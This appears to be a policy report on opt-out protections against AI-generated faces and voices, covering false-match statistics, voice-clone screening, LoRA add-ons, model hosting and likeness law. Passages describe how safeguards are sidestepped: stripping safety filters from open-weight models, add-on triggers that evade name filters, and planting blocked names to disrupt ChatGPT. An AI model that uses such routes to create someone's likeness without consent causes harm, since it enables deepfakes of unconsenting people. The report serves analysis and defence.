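Pham and colleagues used a broader test to check whether their edited models still drew a person. They asked a multimodal AI model to compare a generated picture with a reference photo on body outline, the colors of skin, hair and clothing, and the face. The picture could score well even if the face was partly distorted. This test could catch the teacher in a blurred or half-hidden pose, but outline and clothing color also match anyone of similar build in a similar coat.

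Running such a comparison against ten thousand people for every picture would be too slow. A company could first use face embeddings with a loose threshold to find a few possible matches, then run the slower model only on those. That would help with distorted faces and many cartoons, but not with the figure seen from behind, because there would be no face to match.

The company must also decide whether its list covers drawings. A newspaper caricature of a politician is meant to be recognizable. The company could allow such caricatures by applying the list only to photorealistic pictures, but a pupil could then post a humiliating cartoon of the teacher that everyone at the school recognizes.

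### Blocked voices

Speech companies began using lists of blocked people before they had consent registries to consult. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, lets users clone a voice from a recording and screens the recordings against a list called "No-Go Voices". In *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), the company said the list covered hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. It also acts against users who try to generate a blocked voice, which addresses repeated attempts.

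The list began with political figures, including those in US and UK elections, according to an earlier version of the help page *What are No-Go Voices?* The current version covers "prominent public figures". ElevenLabs chooses who goes on the list. The page's explanation of why the company doesn't add more voices mentions work with industry partners but no way for a person to apply. The actor might be on the list without knowing, but the teacher almost certainly isn't.

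ElevenLabs calls the screening proprietary and hasn't published how often it fails, though its *Safety* page says its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users or miss malicious ones. The best outside evidence is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), which tested six voice tools with politicians' voices. Two tools, Speechify and PlayHT, produced convincing clones in all 40 of their test runs. Only ElevenLabs recognized and blocked US and UK politicians, but its tool still cloned major politicians from the EU. The company says it is still extending the safeguard to other languages, so a listed speaker may be less well protected outside English.

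For people who aren't on a list, protection depends largely on how the company asks for consent. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies didn't take basic steps to stop unauthorized cloning. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* names them as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked users to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed. The pupil could tick the box and upload a recording of the teacher's lesson.

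Some companies ask for a recording of a specific statement before they clone a voice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found this requirement at Descript, Invideo AI and Veed. If the software checks that the same person spoke the statement and the voice sample to be cloned, the teacher is protected without joining a list or giving anyone her voiceprint, because the pupil has no recording of her reading those words. He could still fake one with another company's cloning tool, so the check also has to detect synthetic speech. ElevenLabs requires a technical verification for its professional cloning tool.

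Checking voices when users upload them is efficient because one clone can serve thousands of people. In November 2024, the Rights Alliance (2024), which acts for rightsholders, got ElevenLabs to remove a clone of *Hitman* video game actor David Bateson's voice after 7,500 people had used it. If his voiceprint had been on the list, the company could have stopped the clone at the first upload. But upload checks miss clones made before a person joined the list, so the company also needs to compare each new voiceprint with every clone it already stores.

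ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, lets anyone report that someone has used their voice without consent. The teacher can do this only after she finds out that a clone exists.

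## Lookalikes, shared names and false matches

Software that checks faces against an opt-out list will sometimes block a picture of someone who isn't on it. Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition at NIST, cites Apple's claim that Face ID accepts a stranger's face about one time in a million (Grother (2026), *Face Recognition*). That rate is good enough for unlocking a phone, which compares each face with one owner. A company with 10,000 people on its list makes 10,000 comparisons for every face, any of which could produce a false match.

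### How a longer list multiplies mistakes

Let $f$ be the false match rate and $N$ the number of people on the list. A face that belongs to nobody on the list avoids one false match with probability $1-f$. If the comparisons are independent, it avoids all of them with probability $(1-f)^N$. The chance that it wrongly matches at least one person is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

With $f$ at one in a million, $P$ is 0.1% for a registry of 1,000 people, 1% for 10,000 and 63% for a million. Software that works well for a small registry would refuse most ordinary photos if a million people joined.

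The company can compensate by raising the match threshold. To keep $P$ at 1%, it needs

$$f = 1 - 0.99^{1/N} \approx \frac{0.01}{N}$$

so a list 100 times as long needs a false match rate about 100 times lower. A higher threshold also misses more pictures of the people on the list. The last two columns of this table use invented scores to show the effect. Scores between strangers follow a bell curve around 0, scores between two pictures of the same person follow one around 0.7, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1.

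| People on the list | Wrong hits at a fixed rate of one in a million | False match rate needed for 1% wrong hits | Threshold | Listed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 0.48 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million | 0.52 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 100 million | 0.56 | 8.3% |

Real software does better than this on good photos. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's program missed 0.15% of the people it should have found while wrongly flagging one search in 1,000. NIST's largest test now searches 12 million people, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which ranked first in that test, cut its errors on border photos by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a list of 12 million other people, and ten programs picked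 him out from later photos, including one in profile.

For portraits, then, a list of a million may be practical. But users upload blurry screenshots, and image models draw faces at odd angles. Grother warns that on such pictures software can both miss true matches and report false ones. Both errors become more common when the head is turned, and two different people can score as a match when one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels.

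There is less evidence on generated faces. Alper and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between one program's scores and people's judgments of resemblance. Nobody has published a false match rate for generated faces against a long list of people who opted out. A company can't know which row of the table applies to it until it measures its own rate.

### Why most hits would be false

Even a 1% error rate can produce a list of hits that is nearly all mistakes. Suppose a service checks ten million faces a day against 10,000 people, and one face in 10,000 really belongs to someone on the list. At the threshold of 0.48, the software catches about 988 of the 1,000 genuine cases. It also flags about 100,000 of the others. If $\pi$ is the share of faces that belong to listed people and $h$ the share of those that the software catches, the share of hits that are genuine is

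$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)P} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.988}{0.0001 \times 0.988 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

About 99 of every 100 refusals would involve someone who was not on the list. Raising the threshold to 0.56 would cut false matches to about 1,000 a day, so roughly half of all matches would be genuine, but the software would miss 83 real cases a day instead of 12.

The result depends heavily on $\pi$. If one face in 100 belonged to a listed person, half the hits would be genuine even at the lower threshold. The share might be that high for a list of film stars on a service where many users ask for them, but it wouldn't be for a list of teachers.

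False matches have already caused problems in other industries. The US drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC found that the system produced thousands of false matches. In 2023 the agency barred the company from using the technology for five years. Wrongly refusing to generate a picture does much less harm than wrongly accusing someone of theft, but it would happen to far more people.

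### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every comparison is independent and has the same chance of error. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces, which remains even in perfect photos. A better camera prevents many missed matches, but it won't stop a woman with the actor's features from matching the actor.

As an extreme case, suppose 1% of people have faces that wrongly match one listed person in 10,000, and everyone else matches nobody. The average false match rate is still one in a million. But with a million people on the list, the software would wrongly block 1% of users, not the 63% the formula predicts, and it would block nearly every picture those users uploaded of themselves. So the formula can overstate how many people a long list affects without showing how badly it affects them.

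False match rates also depend on who is on the list and who is being searched for. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database produced a false match about 200 times as often as searches for European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to be wrong, but that explains only a small part of the gap. West African women had a much higher false match rate than Eastern European women even though the database held fewer than half as many of them.

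Grother reports how often one program, at one fixed threshold, wrongly matched two different men aged 20 to 35. It did so about once in 24,000 comparisons for two men born in Eastern Europe, and about once in 1,550 for two men born in West Africa. If a registry enrolled 1,000 young Polish actors, a young Polish man who wasn't on the list would have about a 4% chance of a wrong match at that threshold. If it enrolled 1,000 young Ghanaian actors, the chance for a young Ghanaian man would be about 48%. A company would use a stricter threshold, which would lower both rates but not make them equal.

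Some search programs also do more than run $N$ separate comparisons and sort the results. NIST cautions that the formula doesn't apply to these programs, so a company has to measure their errors directly on a list similar to its own.

### Twins and unrelated doubles

Twins are the clearest case of faces that software can't separate. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested prototype programs from companies and universities on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each program's threshold so that it wrongly matched one pair of ordinary strangers in 10,000. Five of the best programs then gave these results:

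| Pair | Share of comparisons wrongly matched |
|---|---|
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |

The few identical twins whom the programs told apart had differences such as a hat or a different face shape. Any threshold high enough to separate twins would also reject most genuine matches. Programs that were better at recognizing ordinary people were no better at separating same-sex twins.

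According to Grother, about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, 58% of whom are the same sex as their sibling. An opt-out list of 10,000 Americans would include about 70 identical twins and 140 same-sex fraternal twins, and most of their siblings would be unable to generate images of themselves.

Unrelated people can also look alike. For *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (2022), published in *Cell Reports*, researchers ran three face recognition programs on 32 pairs of strangers whom the photographer François Brunelle had picked for their resemblance. Half of the pairs matched in all three programs. The two people in each of these pairs had similar genotypes but differed in the microbes they carried and in DNA methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Their resemblance was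 therefore partly inherited, and a haircut or a new camera wouldn't remove it. Because Brunelle had looked for doubles, the study doesn't show how common they are.

### A name that many people share

Because people share names, a name match can point to the wrong person even when the software works correctly. Over the last weekend of November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot would not write "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced an error and ended the chat. Asking the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left did the same. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name "David Mayer"* describes a user who adopted the name in ChatGPT and was also refused.

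Users soon found five other names that broke the chatbot, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* discusses the likely reasons. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about him. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to have his data deleted. Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, did not know why his name was blocked, and nobody could explain why David Faber's was.

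Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the block was for. Many people guessed David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. Others pointed to a theater historian in Manchester who had spent his last years fighting a security list, because checks kept confusing him with a Chechen militant who had once used the name "David Mayer". According to ZME Science, OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

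By the following Tuesday "David Mayer" worked again, while the other five names stayed blocked (The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*). When Entrepreneur asked about David Mayer after the fix, ChatGPT replied that several people had that name and asked which one the user meant. That is the right response to a shared name, and a filter that only matches text can't produce it.

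The filter did not affect developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT’s Mysterious Name Block Raises Censorship Concerns*. So it inconvenienced every David Mayer who used the app but would not have protected any of them from a developer's product. AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* also lists "adversarial vulnerabilities" among the filter's consequences, since anyone who put a blocked name into a web page might have stopped ChatGPT from discussing the page.

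This was a text filter, and OpenAI's image opt-out may work differently. But a company that put names from an opt-out form directly into a prompt filter would have the same problem. If 500 people share a name and one opts out, the filter would also refuse to make a birthday card for any of the other 499. The Decoder judged in *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* that blocking names in prompts would not scale, and Techdirt reached the same conclusion.

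### The actor and her double

Suppose an actor has opted out, and a bookkeeper looks so much like her that the software can't tell them apart. The bookkeeper uploads a selfie and asks for a picture of herself on a mountain. The company refuses, and it will refuse every photo she tries. The actor never asked for that, but she does have reason to worry about a picture of the bookkeeper holding a bottle of diet pills, because viewers would think it showed the actor.

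American courts faced versions of this conflict long before image models existed. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a video rental chain had advertised with Phil Boroff, a professional Woody Allen lookalike, posed with Allen's films. A federal judge in New York found that customers were likely to think Allen had endorsed the chain, and barred Boroff from advertisements that would cause such confusion. He could still work as a lookalike if the advertisement made clear that he wasn't Allen. A New York state judge had ruled similarly in the case of Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis and had appeared in a Dior advertisement. Reynolds could use the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays, but not to suggest in an advertisement that Onassis had taken part.

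*Midler v. Ford* (1988) concerned the imitation of a singer's voice. Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and she declined. It then hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording as possible. The appeals court held that a company may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. The ruling didn't give Midler control over people who naturally sound like her.

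In each of these cases, the judges considered what the company had intended and what the audience would believe. A similarity score doesn't measure either of these. A photo of Boroff in his kitchen would get the same score against a photo of Allen as the picture of Boroff in the advertisement, but only the advertisement was unlawful.

The dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" voice shows how hard it is to tell from resemblance alone whether a voice imitates a real person. Scarlett Johansson said in May 2024 that Sam Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that Sky then sounded "eerily similar" to her. Altman had also posted the word "her", the title of a film in which she plays an AI assistant. OpenAI replied that it had hired a different actress, who used her natural voice, before approaching Johansson, but it still withdrew Sky.

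NPR then asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Sky was closer to Johansson than 98% of them were, but the researchers' software often rated it closer still to Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell. A voiceprint check might have blocked Sky for resembling an actress who had never complained. No court ruled on the dispute. If OpenAI's account is right, a woman lost her place in the product because of how she naturally speaks, but if the company chose her because she sounded like Johansson, the case looks much more like Midler's.

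### Rules for resolving a collision

#### Requiring name and face to agree

When a prompt contains a name, the company can check the finished picture against only the people registered under that name. If only one person on the list has that name, $N$ is 1, and a false match rate of 1% is enough to keep wrong refusals at 1%. With the invented scores above, the threshold falls from 0.48 to 0.23, low enough to catch many rough likenesses that the general check would miss.

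This rule handles most shared names. Someone who wants a birthday card for an uncle called David Mayer would get a picture of an invented man who looks nothing like the registered David Mayer. The bookkeeper would also get her mountain picture, as long as she didn't type the actor's name.

This rule alone would not protect the teacher, because her pupil can upload her photo without naming her. The company therefore also needs a much stricter threshold for unnamed faces, even though it will miss more matches. It could set that threshold separately for each listed person, after comparing that person's face with many photos of other people. Someone with an unusual face could have a low threshold, while someone with many lookalikes would need a higher one and get weaker protection.

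#### Letting people depict themselves

The bookkeeper could also record a live selfie to prove that she is the person in her photos. Because false matches happen repeatedly to the same people, one successful check would prevent many refusals. It is still unfair to make her give a company a face scan because a stranger opted out, and the company should at least delete the scan if she stops using the exemption.

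The exemption could be misused, because software that can't tell the two women apart would accept a photo of the actor as a photo of the bookkeeper. An identical twin could also use the exemption to depict a sister who had opted out. The company could compare each upload with both women's enrollment photos and allow it only if it is closer to the bookkeeper's. Picking the closer of two faces may be easier than judging one face against a fixed threshold. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, a neural network was better than people at telling identical twins apart, but it may not do as well on the photos that users upload.

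Uploads by other people are harder to handle. If the bookkeeper's husband uploads her photo to make an anniversary card, an exemption tied to her account doesn't help him. If the company exempts her face for everyone, strangers can use the exemption to upload pictures of the actor. The company could let her approve named accounts, as people with Sora characters could, so that her husband can use the exemption but strangers can't.

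#### Human review

Human reviewers could check each match before the company refuses a request. At 100,000 false matches a day and one minute each, that would take about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days, who would spend nearly all their time looking at strangers' private photos. Reviewing only the refusals that users contest would be far cheaper and less intrusive.

Human reviewers would correct many of the software's mistakes, because people and software tend to make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the answers of 177 people with those of ten face recognition networks. People and networks agreed to some extent about which pairs of photos of the same person looked most alike, but they disagreed strikingly about pairs showing different people. A pair that looks identical to the software may therefore look quite different to a reviewer. Reviewers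 would still mistake twins and very close doubles for each other.

#### Appeals

The people on ChatGPT's blocked list had no way to contest it. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him, and ChatGPT began producing the name "David Mayer" again only after worldwide news coverage, which the bookkeeper can't count on.

A company might prefer to refuse requests without giving a reason, because this hides who has opted out, but it also makes appeals difficult to offer. The company could offer the live selfie check after every refusal that involves a face, without saying whether anyone matched. The bookkeeper could then appeal, and the pupil would learn little because he can't pass the check as his teacher. The company should remember each successful appeal, so that the bookkeeper doesn't have to appeal again, and raise the match threshold for any listed person whose entry keeps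 blocking other people.

For some pictures, the decision shouldn't depend on who wins the appeal. If the bookkeeper asks for a sexual image and the software finds even a weak match with someone on the list, refusing does her little harm, while wrongly allowing the image could seriously harm the actor. For a picture on a mountain, wrongly refusing her would do more harm than wrongly allowing it. The company can therefore refuse on a weak match for sexual or degrading images and for advertisements, where the courts have worried most about lookalikes, and require a strong match before refusing anything else.

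## Open-weight models and their modified copies

A company's checks on prompts and pictures stop working once the model runs on someone else's computer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users download complete copies that the developer can't control. Suppose the developer grants the actor's request in June, erases her from the weights and replaces the file on its download page. People who download the model in July get the edited version, but those who downloaded it in May still have a model that draws her face when they type her name, and they can share it.

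A filter supplied with the weights doesn't solve this, because it is a separate program that users can leave out. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 1,141 full image models that people had modified and advertised for uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

### How an add-on supplies a face

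Someone who wants a model to draw a person it can't already draw doesn't need to retrain the whole model. They can train a small add-on, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) file, on pictures of that person. Where the original model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$, the model with the add-on multiplies them by

$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ stays as the developer published it, and the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ hold everything the add-on has learned. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with an inner width of 8 contain only 16,000 between them. The add-on files are therefore small and easy to share, and one model can work with thousands of them, each for a different person.

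The original model can already draw faces, so the add-on only has to link a word to one face. That takes far fewer photos than the hundreds Verma and colleagues estimated for models that learn a celebrity from web data. Editing $W$ can't protect the teacher, because $W$ never contained a link to her and $BA$ supplies one. For the actor, $BA$ can restore a link that the developer removed.

The word or phrase that activates what an add-on has learned, called a trigger, doesn't have to be the name of the person the add-on depicts. Of the 23,947 modified models and add-ons that Wang and colleagues found, 77% listed a trigger, and many triggers had little to do with what the model was for. A company that runs other people's add-ons on its servers could block an actor's name in prompts and still produce her face.

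### "Deepfakes on Demand"

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how many models of identifiable people the public could download. It first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a tag they used almost only for photorealistic depictions of real people. There were 34,439 such models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. 80% of the models were labeled as LoRA files.

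Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Film and television performers accounted for 46, musicians for 25, adult performers for 14 and internet personalities for 13. The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, dropped the least used, and labeled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Fewer than 200 of these models were on Hugging Face.

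The actor belongs to the group whose models users download most. The study has less evidence about people like the teacher. Over 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Many uploaders said they had needed only about 20 photos, and the teacher's friends have probably posted that many. But someone who trains an add-on of a private person has little reason to publish it, because strangers won't search for her, so a count of public files would miss most of these add-ons. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't run any of the models, and they couldn't tell how many pictures people had made with the downloaded models.

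### After Civitai's ban

Civitai tightened its rules in stages. In August 2024 it banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but enforced the ban unevenly. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found 323 such requests among 4,847 posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and some of the 323 remained on the site after the ban. In April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model and image based on a real person, including those of private individuals and those that were harmless.

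The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* predicted that the new policy would remove all 35,000 models in the study. Civitai deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which drew on data from Wagner and Cetinic (2025). Civitai had given uploaders a short period before the deletions, during which other users copied files. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate archive site let anyone look up a deleted model and follow a link to its copy.

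Many copies remain available after the original hosts delete them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 41 days of posts from early 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users request sexual fakes. Users had shared links to 1,451 models advertised as sexual, 864 of them for specific people. Nearly all the links led to one archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but anyone could still download them there. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed eight hosting sites up to May 2026, found 997 models that Civitai had removed but an archive still offered. Of all the models they found, 935 advertised a real person's likeness. This lower figure doesn't show a fall from the Oxford count, because they searched for keywords linked to prohibited uses and didn't collect everything with a celebrity tag.

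The ban seems to have made likeness add-ons harder to get. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) read posts from another 4chan community between June and November 2025. Mentions of models, add-ons and similar resources rose briefly in July and August, perhaps because Civitai's users had moved there. But in July one user complained that they had had to make add-ons privately since the ban and could find none for two celebrities. The community's guides linked to 156 add-ons of 141 female celebrities, far fewer than Civitai had offered.

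Removing add-ons helps the teacher less, because people can often make a fake of a private person without one. Cui and colleagues classified 24,105 sexual images and videos and found that 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. Earlier studies found 4.7%, partly because they looked at sites that focused on celebrities. SDXL, the open-weight model behind the largest share of the add-ons, produced 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people. Users can instead give an open-weight editing or video model a single photo. A pupil who does this with the teacher's portrait creates no add-on for a site to delete.

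### Sites that host models and code

A request to a model-hosting site can get a file removed from public view. In July 2025, Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of models that depicted celebrities sexually, as described in its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed some of them but didn't ban the most active uploaders. It asked people to report such models, which is hard for an actor to do when the model depicting them is called "Test model". Banning uploaders might achieve more, since Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files on Hugging Face to only 424 accounts.

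Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", which let visitors use a model in their browser. These matter more to the teacher because they can edit a single photo of a person. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a picture of a clothed woman, and that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. US Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face about the test (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The company could require Spaces to run the same face checks that a hosted model uses.

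Code hosts can remove a program but seldom hold the models. In 2019 GitHub disabled copies of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photos. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used the models they had identified. Only six contained model files, and only 15 had a clearly harmful purpose. Most of the others they could classify were general tools, such as programs for building image workflows, so deleting them would mainly hurt people who use them for other purposes.

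### Sites where people post pictures

Asking the site that displays a picture to remove it is the most dependable route for both women once they have found the picture, because the site can remove it however it was made. Fanvue, where creators sell subscriptions, accepts requests from the person depicted or a representative such as a parent or lawyer. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026) promises to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and to take reasonable steps against "substantially similar" copies, which goes further than the US requirement to look for identical ones.

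Communities can also move when a site bans them. After Reddit closed its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members went to MrDeepFakes, a site devoted to sexual deepfakes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). MrDeepFakes stayed open until May 2025, when its operators said a critical service provider had cut them off.

### Companies that the sites depend on

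Payment processors have changed hosting rules more than any individual's takedown request has. Civitai's card processor cut it off from May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai announced a ban on depictions of real people, which it described as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Many users took their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site, according to 404 Media (2025). In July, Tensor.Art restricted celebrity models too, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* also attributed this change to payment processors.

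This pressure helped the teacher as well as the actor, because Civitai's rule covered private individuals and didn't require them to register. But neither woman can trigger it by writing to a card company, and card companies have little power over a site that takes no card payments. Broad rules also prevent some uses worth protecting. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock.

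Cloud providers can impose filters on the sites they serve. OctoML generated images for Civitai on Amazon's servers, and 404 Media found that users were requesting sexual images of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes the filters that followed, after which Civitai looked for another provider. Two companies that run models for other developers were offering 3,930 of the models in Wang and colleagues' survey. Because these companies generate the images themselves, they could check each image against a list of people who have opted out.

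App stores can remove apps that need only one photo, which again matters most to the teacher. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found over 100 "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Ding and colleagues cover Apple's threat over Grok, a chatbot that users had prompted to make thousands of sexualized images of women and girls. A user who runs an open-weight model on a home computer doesn't need either store.

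### What the developer can do

A developer has the most control before release, because erasing the actor from the model at that stage affects every copy, though a determined user can still add her back. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, but users can retrain it to make sexual videos. Wan produced about two-thirds of the videos that Cui and colleagues collected.

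Updated releases help the actor only as far as people switch to them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022 and still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study. A better model can also lead people to make new add-ons that depict celebrities. Uploads of these jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

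If license terms prohibit depicting anyone without consent, they can cover both women without either having to register. Such terms work against companies that have something to lose. Stability AI's revised terms, which banned sexually explicit images from July 31, 2025, led Civitai to withdraw Stability AI's core models from its own image generator a day earlier (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). An anonymous user at home is unlikely to care about the terms. Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum members knew about laws against sexual deepfakes and carried on.

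### Checking add-ons before publication

Hosting sites could check each add-on before publishing it. The simplest check compares the file's hash with those of files that other sites have removed, and Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share lists of these hashes. Civitai already identified its models by hash, and 404 Media used those hashes to trace copies. This check would catch unchanged copies of the actor's add-ons but miss altered files and new add-ons. It would not help the teacher until someone had found and reported an add-on of her.

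A site could also run the add-on, generate a few portraits and compare the faces with a registry. Maiberg (2025) reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that automated checks can't spot little-known people, but a registry that held the teacher's face embedding would remove that obstacle. The workload would be modest, since Civitai's users trained 446,000 add-ons in 2024, or about 1,220 a day. At ten portraits each, the site would generate about 12,000 images a day, and if 1% of the add-ons wrongly matched someone, staff would review about a dozen false matches a day.

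The main drawback is that the site would have to produce the likeness to find it. Some uploaders say their add-ons tend to produce nudity, so even a prompt for a plain portrait might create a sexual picture of the teacher. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting the model's weights and internal calculations without generating anything, but its authors have yet to test the full method in controlled experiments.

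Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking uploaders for evidence that the person depicted has consented. This would protect the teacher without a registry, though the site would still have to catch uploaders who hide whom an add-on depicts. The evidence would also need to come from the teacher herself. When Civitai users questioned one request in Ghosh and colleagues' data, the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife, and nobody could check. A live selfie from the person depicted, like the one Sora required for its characters, would be harder to fake than an uploader's claim of consent.

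## Which requests the law supports and which can be refused

Most likeness laws apply to people who publish a picture or use it to sell something. An actor can often sue a company that puts her generated face in an advertisement, but she has much less legal support when she asks a developer to stop its model from depicting her at all. In many places, the developer can lawfully refuse. The table shows what each existing or proposed law lets a depicted person demand, and from whom.

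| Law | Developer of a general image model | User who publishes the picture | Site that hosts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state publicity rights | Little, unless the developer advertises or sells with the likeness | Damages, mainly for commercial use | Varies by state |
| NO FAKES Act (a US bill) | Nothing | At least $5,000 per work | Removal after a notice |
| GDPR (EU) | Erasure or an end to the processing, unless the developer has stronger grounds | The same, except for purely personal use | The same |
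| Denmark's proposed amendment | Nothing specific | Consent before publication | Removal |
| EU AI Act | Machine-readable marks on generated media | A label on deepfakes, for professional users | Nothing specific |

### Publicity rights in the United States

California's main publicity statute lets people recover damages from anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The actor's lawyers could argue that a company selling subscriptions to an image generator uses her face in its product. The company would reply that it sells a general tool and that the user chose the picture.

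Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorization. An add-on trained on the actor's face fits that description, but ChatGPT doesn't. Neither state's law helps the teacher much against the developer of the model her pupil used.

### The NO FAKES Act

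The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over a person's voice and appearance. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, from the law firm Manatt, counts the May 2026 bill as the fourth version in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended it in June. The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), covers "digital replicas", meaning new, computer-generated and highly realistic representations that people can readily identify as a particular person, so a cartoon of an actor wouldn't count.

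The bill would prohibit publishing a replica without permission. It would also prohibit distributing a product that is primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. It would protect anyone who distributes other tools that can make replicas. Someone who uploads an add-on that replicates the actor to a model-sharing site could therefore owe her $5,000, and a site that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe $750,000 for hosting it. The developer of the underlying image model would owe nothing. A company with a public feed of generated videos, as OpenAI had with Sora, would probably have the same duties as a host for that feed.

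Unlike a request not to be depicted, a notice under the bill can't cover pictures that nobody has made yet, because it must identify the person, the particular file or product, and where to find it. Sites built around user uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the reported file's "digital fingerprint", which the bill defines as an identifier so specific that a false match is effectively impossible. A cryptographic hash meets that standard, but a face embedding doesn't, and a user could defeat many fingerprints by cropping the picture. Sites wouldn't otherwise have to search for replicas.

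Under the bill, the person who posted the file could contest its removal, but would have to sign the objection in front of a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, while a complainant can sign electronically. The site could then restore the file, but no sooner than 14 days after receiving the objection, so a satirical video removed ten days before an election would stay down until after the vote. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the file is satire would count as a knowing falsehood.

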